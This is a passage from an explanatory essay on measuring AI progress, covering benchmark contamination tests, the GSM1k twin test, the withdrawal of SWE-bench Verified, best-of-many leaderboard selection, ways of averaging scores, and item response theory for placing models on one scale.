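3. Subtract the second figure from the first. A model that never saw the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other, so the difference should be about zero.

To make the test more sensitive, Oren and colleagues divide the items into about 50 groups, shuffle within each group, and test statistically whether the average difference is above zero. They tried this on a model they had trained on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. It detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. Detection became reliable at around four copies. They found little sign of contamination in four public models on eight benchmarks. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applies the same test to multilingual benchmarks and flags several for the 7-billion-parameter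 Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models.

The order test cannot detect reworded items, or items scattered over many web pages in no particular order. It can give a false alarm if the published order carries meaning, such as when questions run from easy to hard. It also requires log-probabilities, which many commercial services do not supply for text the user chooses. A positive result proves that the model was trained on the file, but not how much, if at all, this raised its score.

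Writing a new test that closely resembles the old one makes it possible to estimate the effect of contamination in points. The data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and reported the results in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty, without help from any language model. A second group solved each problem without seeing the answer, and Scale AI discarded those on which the two answers differed. After the checks and a final selection to match the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, 1,205 of 2,108 problems remained. People found it hard to tell the new set, GSM1k, from the original. When asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 22 percent of the time, against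 20 percent by chance. People working for 15 minutes also solved about as many problems from either set.

Models did up to 8 points worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The drops were concentrated in certain families, above all Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the affected models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. A small gap for any one model is weak evidence, because at an accuracy of about 70 percent, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two tests of this size is about 3.6 points. A pattern across a whole family is better evidence.

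Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the strongest models' good results. The models may have learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test, or their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully. They lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to have cleaned the data for that model alone. They also found that memorisation explains only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest, and one of the worst affected models assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or chosen the version that did best on GSM8K.

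A twin test reveals only gains specific to the published items. In the MuSR experiment, training on copies of one half raised scores on the other half by the same amount, so a twin of MuSR might have shown no drop. A twin also stays useful only briefly, because evaluators have to send the questions to the companies whose models they test.

Tests made only of recent items avoid much of this trouble. The evaluator counts only items that first appeared after the model's training data end. LiveCodeBench does this with programming contests and MathArena with mathematics contests, while LiveBench regularly replaces its questions. The top MathArena score of 97 percent cannot come from memorised contest papers if the model's training ended before the contests took place. Unsolved problems, such as those in FrontierMath Erdős, are safer still because there were no published answers for a model to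 have seen.

Dated tests do not control for practice on similar problems, and new contests often reuse old ideas. Contests also vary in difficulty from one edition to the next. The small Qwen model in the contamination experiment was released between the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME. After clean fine-tuning, it scored 29 percent on the 2024 edition and 22 percent on the 2025 edition. The drop might come from contamination or from a harder contest. It might also be chance, since each edition has 30 problems and the gap is about two of them.

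### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task programming benchmark it had helped create, and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that some tasks are faulty. Of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 often failed, at least 59.4 percent had defective tests or descriptions. The second is contamination, since the tasks come from public programming projects and many developers train their models on those projects' code, including the fixes.

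OpenAI tested what three models remembered by giving GPT-5 the details of each task and letting it question them for up to 15 turns. A judging model then rated how much of the task each had revealed. GPT-5.2 reproduced the code change that human programmers had made when it was given a fragment of one task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both the description and the solution when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but no count of remembered tasks, so the test shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many.

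Some evidence links exposure to the score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not mention. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django, the software project concerned, had added such a setting around version 4.1. A programmer who knows Django well might have remembered this too, so it is hard to separate contamination from ordinary expertise here. Either way, the score would mislead someone who reads it as a measure of skill on unfamiliar code.

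OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer traces of memorised tasks and no fix memorised in full. It later retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, as described earlier.

### Practice on the same kind of task

A model can improve on a test without seeing any of its questions, much as a student improves by working through past papers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and stress that it is "not a malpractice". They estimated its effect by comparing 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, when developers had begun to mix more question-and-answer material into their training data. They fitted this equation:

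accuracy = chance score + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the computing power used in training, c is the level at which models begin to beat chance, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal computing power. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested the models again. The newer models' lead nearly disappeared. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar material. By one measure of progress at a given level of computing power, the improvement since November 2023 shrank to a sixth of its apparent size.

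A further experiment suggests that leaked questions were not the main cause. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead when the evaluators checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models did lead when the evaluators listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as in MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the evaluators switched its questions to the continuation format. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, so the newer models had mainly become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

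Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found something similar for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained all the models, rewarding each one first for solving a single example with a known answer, and then for giving the answer it gave most often to each benchmark question. This nearly closed the gap. Models trained on the output of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage, so some fine-tuning does add more than familiarity with the task.

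Both results come from fairly small models, and it is debatable what equal scores after practice mean. The results show that a little practice could close the lead, but not that the lead was imaginary, because a user who takes a model as it comes benefits from whatever practice the developer provided. That benefit counts as growth in capability if the claim is about how well current models answer exam questions, but a reader who hears "35 percent more capable" probably has something broader in mind.

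### Publishing the best of many results

A developer can also raise its published score by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, the voting leaderboard that later became Arena, and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its 2025 release of Llama 4. Several members of the research team worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

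The bias arises because every rating is partly luck, so the version with the highest rating tends to have been lucky as well as good. If all the versions are equally good, the highest rating is expected to exceed their true rating by 0.56 standard errors with two versions, 1.5 with ten and about 2.0 with 27. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical versions would gain about 20 points, which raises its expected share of votes against an equal opponent from 50 to 53 percent.

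LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain fades as new votes come in. The same arithmetic gives that figure with a standard error of about 5. LMArena also objects to a simulation in which ten versions yielded a gain of about 100 points, because Singh and colleagues assumed how widely the versions' ratings would vary. This criticism is fair, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* elsewhere gives a gain of only about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena also points out that the ratings of the two identical copies lay within each other's margin of error. This is correct but does not help its case, because a developer who can discard the lower of two such ratings gains a higher rank from that error.

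LMArena adds that any developer may test several versions, and that finding the best one is a legitimate use of the site. If the versions really differ, the winner may be a better model. But the developer still has to release the version that won, and Meta did not do this with Llama 4. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena still allows private tests of several versions, but marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release.

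Private testing also gives companies examples of what voters ask. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained on a mixture with 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent of comparisons on a related test, ArenaHard, while a version trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent. They report this as a relative gain of 112 percent. LMArena replied that the figure does not carry over to the leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model.

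The same kind of selection can affect a test whose questions are secret. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated use of one hidden test set as one of the ways information about a test reaches a model. A developer who tries hundreds of versions on the same hidden questions, and keeps each change that raises the score, gradually fits the model to those questions without reading them.

### The effect on a growth rate

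Contamination raises scores, but it does not always raise the growth between them. Suppose again that frontier models' scores rise from 40 to 54 percent in a year, and that contamination accounts for part of each score.

| Points from contamination, start and end | Clean scores | Clean gain in points | Clean relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 40 to 54 | 14 | 35 percent |
| 2 and 8 | 38 to 46 | 8 | 21 percent |
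| 6 and 6 | 34 to 48 | 14 | 41 percent |
| 8 and 2 | 32 to 52 | 20 | 63 percent |

Contamination exaggerates the gain in points only if it adds more points to the final score than to the starting score. If it adds 6 points to both, the gain in points is correct, but the relative gain is too low because the gain is divided by an inflated starting score. The 35 percent figure in this example exaggerates growth only if contamination adds more than 1.35 times as many points to the final score as to the starting score.

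The points that contamination adds to a score may even shrink as models improve, because a memorized answer helps only if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong. If at both dates a model has memorized the answers to 10 percent of the questions it could not otherwise solve, the clean scores are 33.3 and 48.9 percent, a relative gain of 47 percent. Errors fall by 23 percent with or without the contamination, because memorization removes the same share of them at each date. The second row of the table would require the memorized share of these questions to rise from about 3 to 15 percent within the year.

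Such a rise is plausible for a fixed public benchmark, because copies and discussions of it accumulate online while developers train on ever larger collections of text. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 6 points, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points on this 500-task test. Memory could account for the whole gain if earlier models had failed all 31 tasks, but for none of it if they had also solved all 31 from memory. OpenAI reports this count only for GPT-5.2, so the gain excluding memory is unknown.

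The same applies to selecting the best of several versions of a model. If a company submits one version one year and the best of 27 the next, the change in procedure makes its model appear to improve, but the effect of luck roughly cancels out if it picks from 27 versions both times.

Gains from practice on the test task need different treatment, because subtracting them would remove something the models can really do. Projecting them forward is risky, however. Newer models in the comparison by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gained little from further practice, which suggests that much of the 19-point lead on GSM8K was a one-time gain. A yearly rate fitted to scores that include it would predict the same gain again the next year.

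## Averaging scores across tests

A growth figure also depends on how its author combines the tests, even when every score is correct. An average score that rises from 40 to 54 percent could come from these three tests:

| Test | Start | End | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (easy) | 80 | 88 | 8 | 10 percent |
| B (medium) | 35 | 54 | 19 | 54 percent |
| C (hard) | 5 | 20 | 15 | 300 percent |
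| Mean score | 40 | 54 | 14 | 35 percent |

None of the three tests shows a gain near 35 percent, and other ways of averaging them give very different results.

| Method | Calculation | Growth | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the mean score | 54 ÷ 40 = 1.35 | 35 percent | Extra tasks completed by someone who draws equally on all three tests |
| Median | middle value of 10, 54 and 300 | 54 percent | Gain on the middle test |
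| Geometric mean | cube root of (1.10 × 1.54 × 4.00) = 1.89 | 89 percent | Typical factor by which a score was multiplied |
| Mean of the relative gains | (10 + 54 + 300) ÷ 3 | 121 percent | Gain to expect on one test picked at random |

The growth of the mean score is an average of the three relative gains, weighted by starting score. Test A has 80 of the 120 starting points, so its gain of 10 percent gets two-thirds of the weight. C's gain of 300 percent gets 4 percent of the weight. In the mean of the relative gains, each test counts for a third, and C's gain makes up 82 percent of the sum. The median does not depend on how far C's gain exceeds the other two, so it would still be 54 percent if C's score had risen to 50.

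The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of mean. Without C, the mean score rises from 57.5 to 71, or 23 percent. Without A, it rises from 20 to 37, or 85 percent. The lower figure suits someone whose tasks resemble those models could already partly do, and the higher one suits someone tracking progress where there is still plenty of room for it. If every test had risen by 35 percent, all of these methods would have given 35 percent, so the spread between their results is a quick check on how much a headline figure depends on the averaging.

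### The case for the geometric mean

Computer engineers in the 1980s had a similar problem when they compared machines by the time each took to run a set of programs. They often normalised each time by dividing it by a reference machine's time. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions and that engineers should use the geometric mean instead.

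For example, machine P might run two programs in 1 and 10 seconds, and machine Q in 2 and 5 seconds. With P as the reference, Q's normalised times are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Q looks 25 percent slower. With Q as the reference, P's normalised times are 0.5 and 2, so P looks 25 percent slower. The geometric mean of the normalised times is 1 whichever machine is the reference.

The same argument applies to the mean of the relative gains, since a relative gain is a score normalised to the earlier model. That mean is 121 percent, but if the later model is the reference, the earlier one has on average 60 percent of its score, which corresponds to growth of only 66 percent. The geometric mean gives 89 percent whichever model is the reference. The growth of the mean score does not depend on the reference either, because the tests are not normalised separately. Engineers normalise running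 times so that a program that takes hours does not dominate the average over one that takes seconds. Accuracy scores already share a scale from 0 to 100, so there is less need to normalise them.

The geometric mean also works poorly when scores are at or near zero. Unlike a running time, a score can be zero, and a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. If C had started at 1 percent rather than 5, the geometric mean would have grown by 224 percent instead of 89, while the mean score would have grown by only 40 percent instead of 35. Scores on new tests usually start near zero, so this problem is common.

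With the geometric mean, the ranking can also depend on whether one averages scores or error rates. Suppose model X scores 90 and 10 percent on two tests and model Y scores 60 and 20. Y has the higher geometric mean score, 35 percent to X's 30, but X has the lower geometric mean error rate, 30 percent to Y's 57. The ordinary mean puts X ahead either way. So does the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging log-odds, but this method still fails if any score is exactly 0 or 100.

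The geometric mean does not measure how much work is done, either. It gives machines P and Q the same score, although Q finishes both programs in 7 seconds and P takes 11. The ordinary mean is better for a claim about how many tasks models complete, provided the tests are weighted sensibly.

### Weights and overlapping tests

An ordinary mean gives each test the same weight, which is itself a choice. In the example, doubling the weight of test A reduces the growth from 35 to 25 percent, and doubling the weight of test C increases it to 46 percent.

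Weighting tests equally can weight skills very unequally. An average of five coding tests and one writing test mostly measures coding. Gaining 12 points on every coding test raises the average by 10 points, while gaining 12 on the writing test raises it by 2. The five coding tests may also provide little more information than one. By a standard formula, n tests whose results correlate at r provide as much independent information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) unrelated tests. At a correlation of 0.9, five coding tests provide about as much as 1.1 unrelated tests.

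One remedy is to average the tests within each category first and then average the categories. Coding and writing would then each count for half of the overall score. But because there is only one writing test, its faulty questions and random errors would also carry half the weight.

Another remedy is to base the weights on the work people do. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, publishes indexes for individual professions. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights reflect how often each capability appears in real tasks in that field. In the index for finance and accounting, carrying out multi-step office work counts for 30 percent and business knowledge for 25 percent. The same test results can therefore give a different rate of progress for accountants than for lawyers.

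### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis' general index is one of the most quoted single numbers for language models. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, as a weighted average of nine tests in four categories. Each category counts for 25 percent.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
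|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for long business projects | 15 percent |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across business software | 5 percent |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5 percent |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 15 percent |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks at a command line | 10 percent |
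| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete scientific tasks at a command line | 15 percent |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve physics research problems | 10 percent |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts (10 percent) and avoid false answers (5 percent) | 15 percent |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level academic questions | 10 percent |

The categories overlap. Terminal-Bench-Science is in the science category, but its tasks are done at a command line, like those of Terminal-Bench, so a model that gets better at command-line work could gain in two categories. Terminal-Bench-Science and the coding category together make up 40 percent of the index.

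The tests also differ in what counts as success. On GDP.pdf, a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit, but none if the model does something it was supposed to avoid. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo-style rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score with the formula (rating − 500) ÷ 2,000, limited to between 0 and 1. A rise in rating from 1,000 to 1,500 becomes a rise in score from 25 to 50 percent, an apparent gain of 100 percent. If the scale started at a rating of 0 and kept the same top, the score would rise from 40 to 60 percent, a gain of 50 percent. The choice of zero is as arbitrary as on the Arena leaderboard, and it affects any growth rate calculated from the index.

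### What new versions did to the scores

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of the index in 2026. Version 4.0, in January, dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), and added three new ones. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 as a result. That is a drop of 32 percent, although no model had become worse.

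Version 4.1 followed in June. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a saturated test, replaced three others with harder editions and gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which the model takes many steps using software tools. Scores fell again, and the gaps between models changed. A few days earlier, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* had used the old version to report that Claude Fable 5 performed 5.7 percent better than Claude Opus 4.8. On the new version, Fable 5 led by 60 to 56, or 7 percent.

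A change of grader can also move the scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the language models that mark some of the answers and updated one of the tests. It said these changes raised scores slightly. Claude Opus 5 had scored 61 at its launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, and scored 63 after the changes.

Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its index in version 4.2, released in September. It had held back changes to keep the index stable during a run of major launches, but decided that models were advancing too quickly to wait for version 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20 to 40 percent, to make the index harder to game. Version 5.0 raised this to 60 percent in October.

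The best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 with version 5.0 of the index, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. IT之家 attributes this to the removal of scores that developers had inflated by training towards public questions. That may be part of the reason, but version 5.0 also gave more weight to agent tasks, on which open-weight models may be weaker. The change in the total score is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

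By November, the index included only one of the ten tests from version 4.0, in a revised edition, and successors to three others. Comparing January's top score of 50 with the 58 that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved on version 5.0 would give growth of 16 percent. That figure is a very poor measure of the models' progress because it also reflects the change in tests.

### Linking an old set of tests to a new one

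The three-test example shows how replacing a test distorts measured growth. Suppose that at the end of the year the author retires test A because it is nearly saturated and adds test D, on which the later model scores 10 percent. The later model's average on B, C and D is 28, so the published index falls 30 percent, from 40 to 28, even though the model improved on every test that year.

Statisticians who compile price indexes have the same problem when a product disappears from the shops. They can record the prices of the old product and its replacement in the same month, and use the ratio between them to join the two series. The equivalent for benchmarks is to run the same model on both sets of tests:

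link factor = score on the old set ÷ score on the new set = 54 ÷ 28 = 1.93

If next year's best model averages 42 on the new set, its linked score is 42 × 1.93 = 81. The series is then 40, 54, 81, with growth of 35 percent in the first year and 50 percent in the second.

The linked score of 81 is no longer a percentage, and another year of 50 percent growth would take it to about 122. The second year's growth also depends on linking the tests by ratio. Adding the 14-point gain to the old score gives 54 + 14 = 68, which is growth of 26 percent instead of 50 percent.

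Linking also doesn't settle which set of tests gives the right growth rate. If the earlier model would have scored 2 percent on D, its average on the new set would have been 14 percent. The same two models would then show first-year growth of 100 percent on the new set and 35 percent on the old one. Authors tend to replace tests near the ceiling with tests near the floor, where relative gains are larger, so a series linked by ratio can show faster growth even if the models aren't improving any faster.

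Linking also assumes that the factor is the same for every model, but it differed between models when the Artificial Analysis index changed in June. The version 4.0 scores in this table come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard dated June 7, except Fable 5's, which The Decoder reported. The last column shows growth from the top score of 50 in January to Opus 5's launch score of 61 on version 4.1, calculated using each model in turn as the link.

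| Model used as the link | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Fall in score | Growth since January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 8 percent | 32 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 9 percent | 34 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 9 percent | 34 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 15 percent | 43 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | 20 percent | 52 percent |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 22 percent | 56 percent |

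Without any link, growth would be 22 percent. Rounding could shift the linked figures by a few points, and the two sources may have used different settings for some models, but neither is likely to explain a range from 32 to 56 percent. The three models at the top give similar figures and are the natural links for a series about the frontier, but the result holds only for models that resemble them. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the old version and lower on the new one, so no single factor could convert both scores correctly.

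Sometimes two versions of an index have too few models in common to link their scores well. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, matched 87 models in an online gallery to their pages on the Artificial Analysis site in early November and found version 5.0 totals for only 15. He warns that score differences between versions may reflect the tests as well as the models. That month, the website Globaia stopped using the index for its chart of the AI race because version 5 covered only the newest models and the chart goes back to 2023.

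Artificial Analysis now uses a separate measure, the Progress Index, to chart change over time in its *AI Trends*. The index places models released since November 2022 on one scale by a statistical fit to results from many tests. Artificial Analysis still uses its Intelligence Index to compare current models.

### Diverse tests make rankings less stable

Some researchers combine rankings instead of averaging scores. Each test ranks the models, as a voter ranks candidates, and a voting rule combines the rankings. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) proposed a set of such rules because they thought that ranking by mean score may have created an "illusion of progress". The tests do not need to share a scale, but the resulting rankings do not show how much better one model is than another.

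Voting has a known weakness, which Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied to language models. They adapted a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections. With at least three tests and three models, no method that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings.
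- No single test decides the result by itself.
- If every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.

Popular benchmarks that rank models by their share of pairwise wins break the last condition. In an example by Zhang and Hardt, four tests rank three models P, Q, R, three tests rank them Q, R, P, and two rank them R, P, Q. P and Q tie, because each wins 10 of its 18 comparisons. Then a fourth model, S, is added just below Q on every test. Q beats S on all nine tests and P beats it on only six, so Q now leads P by 19 wins to 16, even though each test still ranks P and Q in the same order as before. (The paper's fraction for P corresponds to 17 wins, an error that does not affect the overall order.)

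Faulty questions can also change which model has the higher average score. Suppose model X scores 90 on one test and 40 on another, while model Y scores 70 and 56, so X leads on average by 65 to 63. If half the answer keys on the first test, which has four options per question, were replaced with random ones, X would score about 57.5 on it and Y 47.5. X would still lead on that test, but Y would lead on average by about 52 to 49. The random keys halve the gap between the models on the first test, which affects their order in the same way as giving that test less weight. Faulty questions in real tests also reduce a test's effective weight in the average.

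Zhang and Hardt measured this instability in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They compared it with diversity, which is how much the tests within a benchmark disagree about the order of the models. Diversity is zero if all the tests give the same ranking and close to one if the rankings are random. The more diverse benchmarks were also more unstable. When instability is plotted against diversity, no benchmark did better than the straight line between two useless extremes, a single test repeated many times and a set of random rankings.

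The instability measure is the largest disturbance possible from changes that leave each test's own ranking intact. Ordinary changes would usually disturb the results less. The trade-off is an observation about 18 existing benchmarks, since Arrow's theorem does not cover averages of scores and does not predict how large the effect will be. Still, it means that adding more varied tests is not enough to make a growth figure more trustworthy. A broader set represents more of what people mean by capability, but its total depends more on the weights.

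### Profiles instead of a single number

The alternative is to report several scores. In Raschka's gallery, Mistral Large 4 has an Artificial Analysis total of 26, which is close to the average of its scores of 41 for knowledge work, 19 for coding, 13 for science and 32 for general questions. Someone choosing a model for office work would find the four scores far more useful than the total. The leading models also do better on some tests than on others. IT之家 reports that no model came first on all nine tests when version 5.0 appeared. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 led on FrontierCode and GPT-6 Astra led on Terminal-Bench-Science.

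ADeLe, a framework by Zhou and colleagues, describes models on 18 dimensions of ability and knowledge. It rates how much each test item demands on each dimension. A model's level on a dimension is the demand at which the model succeeds about half the time. Because the ratings describe the items, a model's level does not depend on which other models took the test, and researchers can add harder items without starting a new scale. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses the framework to track progress over time, with data from a follow-up project that aims to anchor the scales in the abilities of the world's population.

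Profiles also have drawbacks. Language models rate the items in ADeLe, so mistakes in their ratings carry over into the profiles. Each dimension needs enough items at several levels of demand, which makes testing more expensive. With 18 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, two equally good models would show about one significant difference by chance, on average. And if one model is better at reasoning and another knows more, the profile does not establish which is better overall.

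A profile can show that models advanced quickly on some dimensions and hardly at all on others, but anyone who wants a single yearly growth percentage still has to choose weights for the 18 dimensions.

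## Placing different tests on one scale: item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

An average can compare only models that took the same tests, and models released a few years apart share very few. In data from Epoch AI, LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in February 2023, scored 54 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has no GSM8K score but has scores on two much harder tests, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. Giving both models all three tests wouldn't help much, because each test would be too easy for GPT-5 or too hard for LLaMA-65B.

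Models released between LLaMA-65B and GPT-5 can connect the two. GPT-4o mini has scores on both GSM8K (91 percent) and OTIS Mock AIME (7 percent), so it can be compared with LLaMA-65B on the first test and with GPT-5 on the second. This is similar to linking two versions of an index through a model scored on both, where the result depended heavily on which model was used. A statistical fit uses all the available links at once and allows for the S-shaped relation between ability and score.

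### Ability and difficulty in one formula

Exam designers have a similar problem when students sit different papers. They developed item response theory, which treats each student's ability and each question's difficulty as unknown numbers and infers both from who answered which questions correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to language models. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the work. Their formula is:

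score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the capability of the model.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark, which equals the capability of a model that would score 50 percent on it.
- α is the benchmark's discrimination, or slope: how steeply the score rises with capability.
- σ is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve as before, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent.

Chess sites do something similar when they give ratings to puzzles as well as to players.

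Solving the formula for C − D, the distance between a model and a test, gives the log-odds of the score divided by α. Suppose α is 1 for every test. A model that scores 88 percent on a test has odds of 88 to 12 and log-odds of about 2, so it is about 2 units above the test. A model that scores 27 percent on the same test has log-odds of about −1, so it is about 1 unit below the test. The two models are therefore about 3 units apart. A second test can extend the scale to a model that never took the first.

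| Model | Score on test 1 | Score on test 2 | Capability, if test 1 has difficulty 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27 percent | no score | −1 |
| Middle | 88 percent | 27 percent | 2 |
| New | no score | 73 percent | 4 |

The middle model is 2 units above test 1 and 1 unit below test 2, so test 2 is 3 units harder. The new model is 1 unit above test 2, which puts it 5 units above the old one, although no test was given to both. The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 2 percent on test 2 and the new one about 98 percent on test 1.

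These distances depend on α. If test 1 had an α of 2, the same scores of 88 and 27 percent would put the two models only 1.5 units apart. Comparing the steepness of two tests requires at least two models that took both. If the models' log-odds differ by 1 on the first test and by 2 on the second, the second test is twice as steep.

A benchmark is steep when its questions are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a short stretch of the scale. A steep test separates models well near its difficulty and poorly elsewhere. In item response theory, an information curve shows how precisely a question measures people at each level of ability, as a comment on *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. For right-or-wrong questions, the information is α² × p × (1 − p), where α is the question's steepness and p is the chance of success. A question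 that a model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly therefore provides about five times as much information as an equally steep one with a 95 percent chance. As a result, a fitted index gives more weight to tests near a model's level, whereas an ordinary average weights all tests equally.

Item response theory works from answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on each benchmark because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. A model's answers to the roughly 16,000 questions in MMLU therefore became a single number. The researchers acknowledge that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight.

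### Fitting all the scores at once

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four in five were missing. The formula has one unknown for each model and two for each benchmark, and a computer estimates all of them together:

1. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1.
2. It uses the formula to predict each of the 1,324 scores.
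3. It adds up the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty for large values of the unknowns.
4. It adjusts the unknowns to lower this total, and repeats from step 2 until the total stops falling.

Statisticians call the penalty regularisation. Without it, a model that scored 100 percent on every test it took would have no best estimate, because a higher capability would always fit slightly better. But the penalty also shifts all the estimates slightly, which matters most for models with few informative scores.

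The fit leaves out missing scores, so they don't have to be estimated. But the benchmarks need enough models in common, so Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four of them. A looser rule gave similar capability estimates for most models but produced more outliers. The difficulty of new benchmarks is hard to estimate because most models score close to zero on them. Scores on the flat part of the curve give little information about where its middle lies, and Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates the difficulty of the hardest tests.

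The fit also cannot correct for selective reporting. If a developer leaves out the tests on which its model did badly, the model's estimated capability will be too high. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some tests itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores even when they are bad for the developer. It also warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, in which case these models are further behind the best closed models than the index shows.

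### How well one number predicts the scores

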